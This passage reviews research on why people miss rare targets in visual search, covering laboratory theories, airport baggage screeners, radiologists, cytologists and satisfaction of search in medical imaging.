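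Even in the 2016 experiment, recognition failures were not negligible. If people missed 40 of every 100 targets, for example, they never looked at about 30. They looked at the other 70 or so but failed to report about ten of those, or one in seven. This share depends heavily on the task. *Fixated but Failed to See*, a conference paper on such errors, gives a range of 2% to 34% across studies.

In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (Hout, Walenchok and colleagues, 2015), people also looked for a common and a rare target in the same search. They were less likely to look at the rare one, took longer to reach it and took longer to recognise it once they were looking at it. When pictures appeared in rapid succession at a fixed pace, so that nobody could end a search early, people still missed more of the rare targets. Early stopping is therefore not necessary for the effect.

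Peltier and Becker proposed an explanation for the failures of recognition, based on how long people looked at each object. In a drift diffusion model, a person looking at an object gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". When targets are rare, the person may start closer to the "not a target" boundary. They would then need less evidence to dismiss a harmless object and more to accept a real target, so they would dismiss faster and accept more slowly. Random noise would sometimes push the evidence about a real target over the wrong boundary, and the person would miss it. The eye-tracking data fit this account, since at low prevalence people spent less time on each harmless object and more time on each target.

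According to another theory, people limit the time they spend on each object and shorten that limit when targets are rare, so they don't look at some targets long enough to recognize them. This would explain the brief looks at harmless objects, but not the longer looks at targets.

In both theories, expecting no target affects how people weigh what they see. Expectation may also affect whether they become aware of an object at all. In *Predictions about object categories gate awareness of focally attended objects*, Zivony and Eimer showed 613 people rapid streams of images at the point where they were looking. People's expectations could keep them from noticing an object even when they were paying full attention to it. If this also happens in ordinary searches, searchers miss some targets because they never become aware of them and so have nothing to judge. However, the images in the study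 changed very quickly, whereas a bag or a mammogram stays on the screen for seconds or longer.

Many misses may be random. Wolfe (2024) found that most errors in a basic visual search task appeared to be random rather than caused by the target's position or the arrangement of objects. A person who misses a target in such a task could often find the same one on another attempt.

### Moving displays and the activation threshold

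Becker and colleagues compared still and moving displays in 2024 because a quitting threshold does not directly apply to a display that changes continuously, such as a radar or sonar screen. If early stopping causes most misses of rare targets, rarity should raise the miss rate less on moving displays than on still ones.

In their first experiment, 193 people looked for a T or an L among 24 shapes, nearly all of them similar-looking distractors. Some saw a series of still displays, each shown for six seconds regardless of their answer. Others watched the shapes drift across the screen continuously for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target. Targets appeared in either 40% or 10% of the still displays, or of the equivalent six-second periods of the moving display.

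People missed 51.6% of targets at the higher prevalence and 56.5% at the lower one, averaged over still and moving displays. The increase was about the same for both kinds of display. In a second experiment, 115 people looked for Ts and Ls at the same time, with one letter appearing in 40% of displays and the other in 10%. They missed 58.6% of the common letters and 63.2% of the rare ones, and there was again no detectable difference in this increase between still and moving displays.

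Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises an activation threshold, an idea they take from Chun and Wolfe's theory. Before the searcher examines individual objects, the visual system gives each one a level of activation, which depends on how much it stands out and how closely it resembles the target. The searcher then examines only the objects above the threshold. If rarity raises the threshold, the searcher examines fewer objects and may skip a target that looks slightly different from what they expect.

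In a still display, a higher activation threshold also shortens the search, because the searcher runs out of objects to examine sooner. This would explain the earlier quitting threshold. With moving displays, people seem to have watched one area and waited for shapes to drift into it, since the targets they found were mostly near the upper centre of the screen. The activation threshold would determine which of the passing shapes they examined.

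The experiments support this explanation only indirectly. Rarity increased misses by just five percentage points, so the researchers might easily have failed to detect a somewhat smaller effect in moving displays. Participants worked at home without eye tracking, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some may have "quit" the moving display by looking away. A stricter criterion for calling each object a target could produce the same results. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people in the 2016 experiment never looked at most of the targets they missed. However, that experiment used still displays.

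The second experiment also poses a problem for the theory, because raising a threshold shared by all shapes would increase misses of the common letter as well as the rare one. The theory can explain why people missed the rare letter more often only if each letter has its own threshold, or if the mental image of the rare letter is weaker and gives it less activation.

In one of Chan and Chan's experiments, people watched a changing display for two kinds of target, a colour and an orientation. They missed more of the orientation targets when these were the rarer kind, and also when the display contained more objects. But rarity did not make the search less efficient as the number of objects grew. Examining fewer objects when targets are rare would be expected to cause more misses in crowded displays, while ignoring objects below an activation threshold, or demanding more evidence for each one,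 might not.

### Mind wandering

Searching through hundreds of displays with no target is dull, and people's thoughts may drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether this explains the low-prevalence effect by asking people what they were thinking about while they searched.

The analysis included 60 people, who each looked for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The target appeared in 10% of displays for 27 of them and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. The researchers gave no feedback on answers, because people who had just learned they were wrong might have blamed a wandering mind.

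People in the low-prevalence group missed more targets and answered "absent" faster, as is usual when targets are rare. When people in either group reported that their minds had wandered, misses and false alarms were both more likely, and "absent" answers were slightly slower.

Dewis and colleagues then compared several statistical models of whether people found the target. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one model accounts for the data than another. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence.

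| Model | How many times better the best model accounts for the data |
|---|---|
| Mind wandering affects misses, and prevalence affects nothing | (best model) |
| Prevalence affects misses only by causing mind wandering | 9.9 |
| Prevalence affects misses both directly and by causing mind wandering | 9.6 |
| As above, but mind wandering does more harm at one prevalence than at the other | 8.1 |
| Mind wandering has no effect | More than 1,000 |

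A second method, which estimates how well each model would predict new data, did not clearly separate the four models that include mind wandering, but the models without it again did much worse. In the most complex model, low prevalence increased misses even after the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

The evidence that mind wandering is associated with misses is therefore strong, but the evidence that it explains the low-prevalence effect is much weaker. That explanation requires rarity to make people's minds wander more, and the best model contains no such link. Taken literally, that model implies that prevalence has no effect at all. Dewis and colleagues reject this conclusion as extreme and hard to reconcile with two decades of research. They conclude that rarity causes misses by making minds wander and also, to some extent, directly.

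The design may also have made prevalence look less important than it is. Each person was tested at only one prevalence, and the models gave each person their own baseline accuracy. If the low-prevalence group was less accurate, these baselines could account for much of the difference, and a model that left out prevalence would still fit the data well.

The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering after displays with a target, but not reliably more after displays without one. This is also puzzling, because people cannot know in advance whether a display contains a target, so boredom should have affected both kinds. People may judge whether they were paying attention partly by how the search went. Withholding feedback doesn't rule this out, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants noticed many of their own misses without it. But noticing misses cannot fully explain the pattern, because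 the low-prevalence group also reported more mind wandering after finding the target.

Mind wandering could add to the misses at low prevalence, but it cannot produce the whole pattern of results. Both mind wandering and rarity increase misses, but mind wandering also increases false alarms and slows "absent" answers, while rarity reduces false alarms and speeds up "absent" answers. In signal detection terms, mind wandering lowers d′, while rarity mainly makes the criterion for answering "present" stricter. Like a general loss of effort, mind wandering also fails to explain why people miss the rarer of two targets more often in the same session.

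Dewis and colleagues think they may have underestimated the effect of mind wandering, because the frequent questions could have brought people's attention back to the task. They also note that people often found the T even while thinking about something else, and that a weapon hidden in a bag might be much harder to find in that state. An experiment with more complex images and a measure of attention that does not rely on people's own reports would help settle how much mind wandering matters.

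### Which explanations would apply to reading

None of these experiments asked people to read, but several of the explanations do not depend on vision. Hasty key presses can occur in any quick, repetitive task where one answer is nearly always right. Minds can wander during any dull task. People can also set a criterion for any yes/no judgment, including whether a statement is false. That criterion may not become stricter when targets are rare, though, and Levari and colleagues found that it did not when people judged written research proposals.

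Readers can also stop early, by skimming a long text or checking only some of its claims. They have less opportunity to do this with a short text that they read to the end.

The activation threshold does depend on vision, because it applies only when a searcher can see many objects at once and pick out the promising ones by colour or shape. Readers usually can't tell a false sentence from a true one by its appearance. They may still choose to check the claims that seem more suspicious, but they would base that choice on the meaning of the text, and the theory does not cover choices made that way.

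It is less certain that failures of recognition explain why readers miss false claims. *Fixated but Failed to See* lists writers who overlook typos in text they have just read alongside drivers who fail to stop for pedestrians and radiologists who overlook tumours. A reader who expects no errors might miss a false claim in a similar way. But recognising a false claim also takes knowledge and reasoning, which eye-tracking experiments with letters and objects do not measure.

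| Explanation | Prediction | Best evidence | Would it apply to reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty key presses | People notice their misses and correct them if they can | Fleck and Mitroff: corrections cut misses from 27% to 10% at 2% prevalence | Yes, in quick and repetitive tasks |
| Stricter criterion | Misses rise and false alarms fall, while d′ stays the same | Caruso and colleagues: large criterion shift with no reliable change in d′ | Yes, though the criterion may move either way |
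| Earlier quitting threshold | "Absent" answers come sooner, and people never examine some targets | Wolfe and Van Wert: the time people took to answer "absent" followed prevalence | Yes, if people can stop before checking everything |
| Failure to recognise the target | People look at rare targets but do not report them, even when they cannot stop early | Godwin and colleagues: people had looked at most of the rare targets they missed | Possibly |
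| Higher activation threshold | Rarity increases misses even when there is no display to finish | Becker and colleagues: similar effects in still and moving displays | No |
| Mind wandering | People think about other things more often when targets are rare, and miss more targets when they do | Dewis and colleagues: models without mind wandering fitted the data much worse | Yes |

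## Tests with airport screeners and radiologists

Most laboratory experiments tested students and other volunteers, who had little practice at the task and lost nothing by missing a target. Airport screeners and radiologists are trained to search, do it for a living, and know that a miss can be fatal. If the low-prevalence effect came from inexperience or indifference, it should be much smaller among these professionals.

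### Newly trained airport screeners

In 2013, Wolfe and other researchers tested about 125 new US airport screeners as part of their end-of-training assessment. The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

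The screeners missed a larger share of the threats in the first three blocks than in the fourth, so neither recent training nor an assessment that mattered to their jobs had removed the effect. However, the fourth block also added feedback and came after a good deal of practice, so some of the improvement may not have come from the change in prevalence.

Part of the improvement lasted into the fifth block, where the screeners did better than in the first three. According to Caruso and colleagues, a short block with many targets makes people's criterion more lenient, and it stays more lenient when targets become rare again. Practice alone might improve detection, but it would not obviously make people readier to flag a bag. The carry-over therefore suggests that screeners set their criterion partly by how common targets have recently been, which is why researchers have tried bursts of frequent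 targets as a remedy.

### Experienced screeners during long sessions

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), a University of Basel thesis, reports an experiment with 71 professional screeners who had about two years' experience on average. Each inspected X-ray images of cabin baggage in two one-hour sessions, three to five weeks apart. Half the images contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them, raised fewer false alarms and spent less time on each image.

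When Buser calculated d′ in the standard way, it was higher at the lower prevalence. This is surprising because people saw fewer threats and worked faster in that condition. Buser attributes the result to the two bell curves of signal detection theory having different widths in this task. The estimates imply that the curve for bags with a threat is about one and a half times as wide as the curve for harmless bags.

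With curves like these, a stricter criterion raises the calculated d′ even if ability stays the same. In a made-up example with these widths, a screener's false alarm rate falls from 20% to 5%, and the share of threats missed rises from 23% to 41%. The d′ from the standard formula rises from 1.59 to 1.88, so the screener appears to have improved.

Buser therefore attributes the effect of prevalence to the criterion. This argument is slightly circular, because Buser estimated the widths from the same two conditions by assuming that ability was equal in both. But an experiment that used instructions rather than prevalence to change the criterion of 31 security officers suggested a similar difference in width. This makes it more plausible that the stable d′ in other experiments on prevalence hides a real loss from early stopping.

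The instructions told the screeners how common threats would be, but their criterion took time to adjust. During the first 20 minutes, it became more lenient in the session with many threats and stricter in the session with few, and then it settled. Their ability to detect threats did not decline over the hour. One group rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work, while the other worked straight through. The breaks made no difference to detection, but the group without them reported more distress.

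These results bear on a European Union rule that limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. The limit probably comes from laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection over time that typically also brings more false alarms and slower responses. Ghylin and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared baggage screeners' first and fourth hours of work in a laboratory, in a 2007 study summarised by Buser. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell, but a measure of ability did not. The screeners had become quicker to pass a bag, much as people do when targets are rare.

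Research at working airports relies on software that inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images of roughly 1–4% of real bags and records whether the screener flags them. Using such records, Meuter and Lacherez found in 2016 that detection fell by two percentage points during sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute. They had no data on false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners had become worse at spotting threats or less willing to flag them.

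Buser and colleagues followed screeners at a European airport for four months. They analysed data from 22 people who could work for up to an hour at a time and 19 who rotated after 20 minutes. Detection again fell with time only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. Screeners also rejected fewer bags and worked faster as a session went on. Those in the first group could stop early if they felt tired, so results from late in the hour may come mostly from people who were still alert, and the study could understate the decline. The two airport studies show that long sessions need not do much harm. Neither varied how often threats appeared, so they cannot show how many more threats screeners miss because threats are rare.

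### Cancers slipped into a hospital's screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how radiologists read mammograms at two prevalences of cancer. In one condition, the radiologists believed they were reading the mammograms of real patients. Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 50 mammograms with cancers and 50 from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterward. Over nine months, the researchers added these cases, with invented names and records, to the normal screening work of a large academic hospital in Boston.

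Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience read the hospital's mammograms in batches, hours or days after the women's visits. They had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were planted. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it, and none said they had recognised one beforehand. Each planted case went to a single radiologist. Adding these cases raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancers remained rare.

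Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory, in one session of about three hours.

| | In the clinic | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Readings of each planted case | One, by any of 14 radiologists | Six, one by each of six radiologists |
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| d′ calculated from these rates | 1.37 | 1.79 |

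The difference in misses was statistically significant, unlike the difference in false alarms. Radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers in the clinic. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the clinic miss rate is wide, from about 19% to 44%, but its lower end is still above the laboratory's 12%. The laboratory figures exclude any case that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic, so memory cannot explain the improvement. The pattern was similar when Evans and colleagues used only the clinic readings by the six radiologists who later came to the laboratory, though those readings made up just 41% of the total.

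Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory and each of the other eight was found by at least one, so all 15 were visible. If six readers each miss 12% of cancers at random, all six will find a given cancer 46% of the time, which is almost exactly seven in 15. The number of cancers is small, but this is roughly what we would expect if chance played a large part in which cancers the clinic missed.

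The 30% miss rate does not measure how many cancers the hospital normally misses, because some of the planted mammograms came from women whose cancers radiologists had overlooked at the time and recognised only after a later screen. Wolfe makes the same point in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. He also suggests that low prevalence might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses, but that estimate attributes the whole difference between the clinic and the laboratory to prevalence.

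### What else differed between the clinic and the laboratory

In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that something about the setting, rather than prevalence, could have caused the difference. They reply that it would have to make radiologists miss more cancers when they thought they were doing their real job. Motivation should have had the opposite effect, since people presumably try harder for real patients. They also note that laboratory experiments on prevalence usually find more misses and fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

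The reply deals well with motivation, but less well with the consequences of a mistake. A false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, but one in a laboratory study has no effect on a patient. A radiologist in a study may therefore reasonably care about finding the cancers and worry little about false alarms. According to the formula for the ideal criterion, this would make the radiologist more willing to report cancer even if prevalence had stayed the same.

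The error rates also suggest that more than the criterion changed. If the radiologists had only become more lenient, then by the standard equations, cutting their misses from 30% to 12% would have raised their false alarm rate to about 42%, but it was 27%. They found many more cancers with few additional false alarms, which is why the calculated d′ is higher in the laboratory. This difference could be due to chance, because there were only 50 cases of each kind in the clinic. If it is real, the radiologists may have searched each image more thoroughly in the laboratory, either because they expected cancers or because they had nothing else to do.

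A better-controlled experiment would vary only prevalence, but Evans and colleagues explain why nobody can run it. If researchers planted enough cancers to raise the clinic's prevalence to 50%, or even 10%, the radiologists would notice at once that something was wrong. Moving the low-prevalence condition into the laboratory would remove the real stakes and take far too long. To see 50 cancers at 1% prevalence, a radiologist would have to read 5,000 cases, which would take 150 hours at the pace of the laboratory session.

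As a compromise, Evans and colleagues suggest that future researchers also plant cases among women whom a first reading has already sent for further examination. Cancers are much more common in that group, and radiologists know it, so researchers could compare the two stages with real stakes in both. However, the stages also differ in other ways, such as the images available to radiologists.

It is also unclear whether radiologists respond to the prevalence of cancer or the prevalence of suspicious findings. Cancers are rare in screening, but according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, 5–10% of cases may have a finding suspicious enough to need more tests. A radiologist who regularly sends women for further tests may not feel that nearly every case is clear.

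### Cytologists tested under controlled conditions

An experiment published in 2011 avoided the confound between clinic and laboratory. In Boston and South Wales, cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, judged photographs of cells from their own field. Abnormal cells appeared in 50% of the photographs in one condition and in 2% or 5% in the other. At the lower prevalence, the miss rate rose from 17% to 30% in Boston and from 27% to 42% in South Wales. The two groups saw different photographs, so comparing the groups would mean little.

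The cytologists worked in the same kind of setting at both prevalences, but no patient's health depended on their answers. In the mammography study, the readings done in the clinic had real stakes, but the setting was not the same at both prevalences. The miss rate was 13 to 18 percentage points higher at low prevalence in all three groups, so it is unlikely that the difference in setting explains all of the mammography result, or that experts are immune to the effect of prevalence.

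### How misses can rise while ability stays the same

In an experiment published in 2003, Gur and other researchers had radiologists interpret images in a laboratory at several prevalences, and the area under the ROC curve did not change. This seems to contradict the studies of mammography and cytology. However, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalyzed the data in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues regard this change as consistent with a shift in criterion.

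Both results can be true because the area does not depend on the criterion. A reader in such a study rates how likely each case is to be abnormal, and the researchers treat every point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off. If every rating falls by the same amount, the order of the cases stays the same and so does the area.

Suppose a radiologist rates four cancers at 90, 70, 60 and 40 out of 100, and four clear cases at 58, 35, 30 and 25. The cancer has the higher rating in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.94. If the radiologist recalls every patient rated above 55, three patients with cancer and one healthy patient go for further tests. Now suppose cancers become rare and every rating drops by 20 points. The area is still 0.94, but only one cancer is rated above 55, and the other three patients with cancer are sent home.

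Gur's results are therefore good evidence that prevalence did not greatly change the radiologists' ability in that experiment, but they are not good evidence that the miss rate would stay the same in a clinic.

A related set of experiments changed only how many abnormalities radiologists expected to find in the same images. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* reports an experiment in which Reed, Ryan and colleagues asked 22 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in 30 chest X-rays, half of which were abnormal. Each radiologist read the set twice. Before most readings, the researchers told them that 9, 15 or 22 of the images were abnormal. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the area under the ROC curve did not differ significantly with the number they were told.

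Their search times did differ. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalysed this experiment and a similar one by Reed and colleagues, using only the normal images because finding a nodule would have cut a search short. It reports average times of 8–10 seconds per image when radiologists expected nine abnormal images and 17–18 seconds when they expected 22. Expectation alone therefore changed the experts' quitting threshold. The extra time did not measurably improve their ability, but a test with 30 images could have missed a modest benefit. Even the lowest expected prevalence was 30%, about a hundred times the rate in breast screening.

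### How much expertise helps

Feedback has a large influence on the effect in volunteers, so radiologists, who seldom learn about the cancers they miss, might be less prone to it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* by giving medical professionals and novices the same task. Participants saw pictures of white blood cells for two seconds each and decided whether each was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up 50% of the pictures at first and then 20%. Participants did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without, and nobody told them the prevalence.

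With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast when blasts were rarer, though the professionals changed less. Neither group changed much without feedback. Novices who began with feedback kept their strict criterion when they moved on to the version without it, even though half of the cells were blasts again. The newly trained airport screeners had similarly carried over a lenient criterion.

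People who already know that targets are rare show the low-prevalence effect even without feedback. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of pictures, Trueblood and colleagues told novices and experts the prevalence before each block and gave no feedback, and both groups showed the effect. Lyu and colleagues think that such knowledge also explains the results with mammographers and cytologists, who received no feedback on individual answers but knew from their work how rare disease is.

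Experience made no detectable difference in a face-comparison task. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked people to decide whether a photograph showed the same person as the picture on an identity card. In three experiments, both security professionals and other participants accepted a larger share of the fake cards when only 10% of cards were fake than when half were. Neither the length nor the type of the professionals' experience or training predicted how well they did. The first experiment included only 24 professionals, split among three rates of fake cards, which was too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience, but the later two had similar results.

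*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) reports the clearest exception. Ten radiologists and ten novices each searched 2,000 lung images for three kinds of lesion. Half of the images contained a lesion. The most common kind was a bulla, an air pocket so harmless that radiologists often do not mention it. The other two were ground-glass nodules, which can be an early stage of cancer, and cancers. The table shows the share of each kind that each group missed.

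| Lesion | Share of images | Miss rate, radiologists | Miss rate, novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulla | 40% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| Ground-glass nodule | 8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| Cancer | 2% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

The radiologists missed the common, harmless lesions more often than the rare, serious ones. The novices' average miss rate rose as lesions became rarer, although the differences were not statistically significant. Both groups saw the same kinds of images, so the rare lesions cannot simply have been easier to see. Nakashima and colleagues conclude that knowing how serious a lesion is can offset the effect of its rarity. This fits the theory of the ideal criterion, in which a more serious miss justifies flagging a case on less evidence.

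The result is encouraging for searches in which the rare target is also the one that matters most, but the task was much easier than clinical work. Each lesion was a black, grey or white circle that stood out from the blood vessels around it, and the radiologists' d′ was above 4. When targets are this easy to detect, even an ideal observer's miss rate depends less on prevalence than in a harder task. The radiologists also found some kind of lesion in half of the images, so they had little reason to stop searching early. Each radiologist saw only 40 cancers, so the 1.5% miss rate represents about six misses across all ten.

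## Satisfaction of search and inattentional blindness in radiology

The lung images used by Nakashima and colleagues each contained at most one lesion, and participants knew which three kinds to look for. Real patients can have several abnormalities at once, some unrelated to the reason for the scan. Radiologists can therefore miss abnormalities in two ways that rarity alone does not explain. In satisfaction of search, a person misses a target after finding another in the same case. In inattentional blindness, a person fails to notice something in plain view because their attention is on another task.

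*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a clinical review, describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. Her mammogram showed a mass there, which turned out to be cancer. A later CT scan revealed a second cancer in her left breast. When doctors looked at the mammogram again, they found a sign of the second cancer that they had overlooked. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), satisfaction of search can account for up to a third of errors in some types of radiological reading.

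### Chest X-rays with an added nodule

In 1962, Tuddenham suggested that radiologists who find one abnormality become satisfied with the meaning of the image and stop looking. The name "satisfaction of search" comes from this explanation, which researchers did not test for nearly 30 years.

A case like the one above cannot test it, because the sign in the left breast might have been too faint to notice even on its own. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, solved this problem by making two versions of the same chest X-ray. Both showed the patient's real abnormality, and one also contained a simulated nodule, a small round spot, elsewhere in the image. The researchers analysed only what readers reported about the real abnormality. It was identical in both versions, so any difference in detection had to come from the nodule.

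Readers were worse at detecting the real abnormalities when the nodule was present, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. In a later reanalysis of this experiment and a repeat from 2000, readers at a middling level of confidence reported 52% of the real abnormalities without the nodule and 45% with it.

In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten readers to find out whether they had stopped searching early. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, readers found the nodule after 18 seconds and the real abnormality after 25. On average, they kept looking for almost half a minute after finding the nodule. They spent the same total time on images with two abnormalities, one or none.

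Equal total times do not quite rule out early stopping, because examining the nodule takes time too. In a later experiment with chest CT scans, Berbaum and other researchers measured how long readers spent on each part of the scan (summarised in Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Satisfaction of search*). When the researchers added a nodule, readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on all the others. The total barely changed, even though they searched the rest of the scan less. Most of the readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists might divide their time differently.

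### Where radiologists were looking

Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, recorded the eye movements of eight radiologists reading chest images that contained simulated nodules, real abnormalities or both. In this study, the nodules were harder to find than the real abnormalities. The radiologists detected nodules less well when the image also contained a real abnormality, but the nodules did not make the real abnormalities harder to detect. Samuel and colleagues concluded that an obvious abnormality can cause radiologists to miss a subtle one, but not the other way round.

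The radiologists had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. They often looked at a missed nodule for a long time if the image contained no other abnormality, but only briefly if it did. This suggests that they failed to recognise the nodule, since they would not have looked at it at all if they had stopped searching.

However, each radiologist had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of the images. They also spent less time searching images with two abnormalities than images with one. Because the time limit cut so many searches short, it is hard to say what they would have done without it.

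*Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) tested whether adding a nodule to a chest X-ray draws the eyes away from the real abnormality. Twenty radiologists read ten X-rays, nine of them abnormal, with and without an added nodule. They missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there, but spent just as long looking at those abnormalities.

When a reader misses an abnormality, researchers usually judge whether it was a failure of recognition or a deliberate rejection by how long the reader looked at it. This test is crude because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues instead asked 20 readers to describe aloud what they were looking at. By this measure, fewer misses were deliberate rejections than the looking times had suggested.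 Talking also reduced satisfaction of search, perhaps because it made the readers more methodical.

People fail to look at the second target more often in simple laboratory displays than in medical images. When volunteers searched for Ts among Ls, they never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest this is because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas a T can be anywhere. A T is also easy to tell from an L once a person looks at it, but a tumour can resemble normal tissue.

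### Similar targets and limited attention

Because radiologists so often kept searching, researchers proposed two other explanations. One is that finding a target makes people look for more of the same kind, so they overlook targets that look different. The other is that the first target takes up attention or memory needed to find the second.

Experiments with simulated baggage support a bias towards similar targets. People missed the second target less often when it had the same colour as the first or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They missed it least often when the two were identical, such as two pistols. But even then, they missed it more often than when it was the only target, so this bias cannot fully explain the misses.

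Cain and Mitroff tested whether memory plays a part by removing the first target from the screen as soon as people found it. People then missed fewer second targets. Cain and Mitroff attribute this to people keeping a found target in memory while it remains visible, which leaves less capacity for the rest of the search. But removing the target also prevents it from drawing people's eyes back, so memory may not explain all of the improvement.

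Other evidence suggests that attention is briefly unavailable after a find. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* compares satisfaction of search with a lapse in which people miss a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. When people searched a still display, they were similarly more likely to miss the second target if their eyes reached it within about half a second of the first. This can explain only some of the misses, since the radiologists in the timing experiment found the real abnormality an average of seven seconds after the nodule.

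### New evidence for early stopping

Hollingworth and colleagues revived Tuddenham's explanation with a task that resembles radiology more closely than a search for letters does. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each of the main scenes had three versions, with a conspicuous face, a faint face or both. People clicked on every face they found and decided when to move on, but the time limit for the whole set allowed an average of 30 seconds per scene.

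| | 60 people without medical training | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faint face when it was alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Found the faint face when a conspicuous one was also present | 48.1% | 50.0% |

The people without medical training searched for 16.5 seconds when they missed a scene's only face, a faint one, but for only 12.8 seconds in all when they found a conspicuous face and missed a faint one. The radiologists searched for 32 and 21 seconds, respectively. Among the people without medical training, those who tended to stop sooner after a find also showed more satisfaction of search, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.32).

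This is good evidence that early stopping contributes to satisfaction of search when people are short of time. The correlation does not prove it, because less motivated people might both stop sooner and be more easily distracted by a first find. The researchers also recruited the radiologists at a conference, and there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

Stopping sooner after finding a face was partly reasonable in this experiment. The reported rates imply that a face remained hidden in about 38% of the scenes where people without medical training had found nothing, compared with about 21% of the scenes where they had found just a conspicuous face. Someone with limited time therefore had more to gain by continuing to search when they had found nothing.

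Wolfe compares this with picking blueberries. A picker who wants as many berries as possible should leave a bush once it yields berries more slowly than the average for the field, even though some remain. Radiologists who followed this rule would find many abnormalities per hour but leave some patients with a second cancer undiagnosed.

### How the frequency of targets changes the effect

People's expectations about which targets are likely also affect whether they find a second one. In *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) ran ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images, and were the first to show satisfaction of search outside radiology. The size of the effect depended on how common each kind of target was relative to the others, how many targets people expected, and whether they were under pressure from time limits or rewards. Fleck and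 colleagues concluded that the effect arises when people have come to think a particular target is unlikely and are trying to work efficiently. For example, an airport screener who finds an easily spotted water bottle may then miss a box cutter.

Rarity can therefore contribute to satisfaction of search. If most bags with a forbidden item contain only a water bottle, a screener who has found the bottle has little reason to expect a box cutter as well. But satisfaction of search is distinct from the low-prevalence effect.

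Suppose 20 of 1,000 bags contain a box cutter, and ten of those 20 also contain a water bottle. A screener misses three of the ten box cutters in bags without a bottle and six of the ten in bags with one. If the two sets of bags are otherwise alike, the difference shows satisfaction of search. The rarity of box cutters cannot explain it, because both sets are among the same 1,000 bags. To measure the low-prevalence effect, an experimenter would compare the screener's miss rate in the bottle-free bags with the miss rate in bottle-free bags from a set where box cutters are common.

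### Replications with different results

Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the nodule experiment with modern digital X-rays in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 images twice, once with and once without an added nodule. Half the images contained another abnormality, such as a broken rib or a collapsed lung.

At a middling level of confidence, the radiologists reported 35% of these other abnormalities when the nodule was absent and 29% when it was present. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 11.5% to 7.5%. At a fixed false alarm rate of 10%, they would have found about 33% of the abnormalities either way. The nodule made them more reluctant to report anything else, but no worse at telling abnormalities from normal tissue. Shorter searches don't explain this reluctance, because the radiologists spent just as long on the images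 with the nodule as on those without it.

When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed their older experiments, they found the same reluctance and also a loss of accuracy. They do not know why the loss has since disappeared, but suggest that changes in how radiologists train and work may be responsible. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues also found that satisfaction of search reduces both hits and false alarms, whereas fatigue mainly reduces hits.

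People also usually adopt a stricter criterion when targets become rare. A fall in both a radiologist's hits and false alarms is therefore not enough to tell whether the cause is finding a first abnormality or low prevalence.

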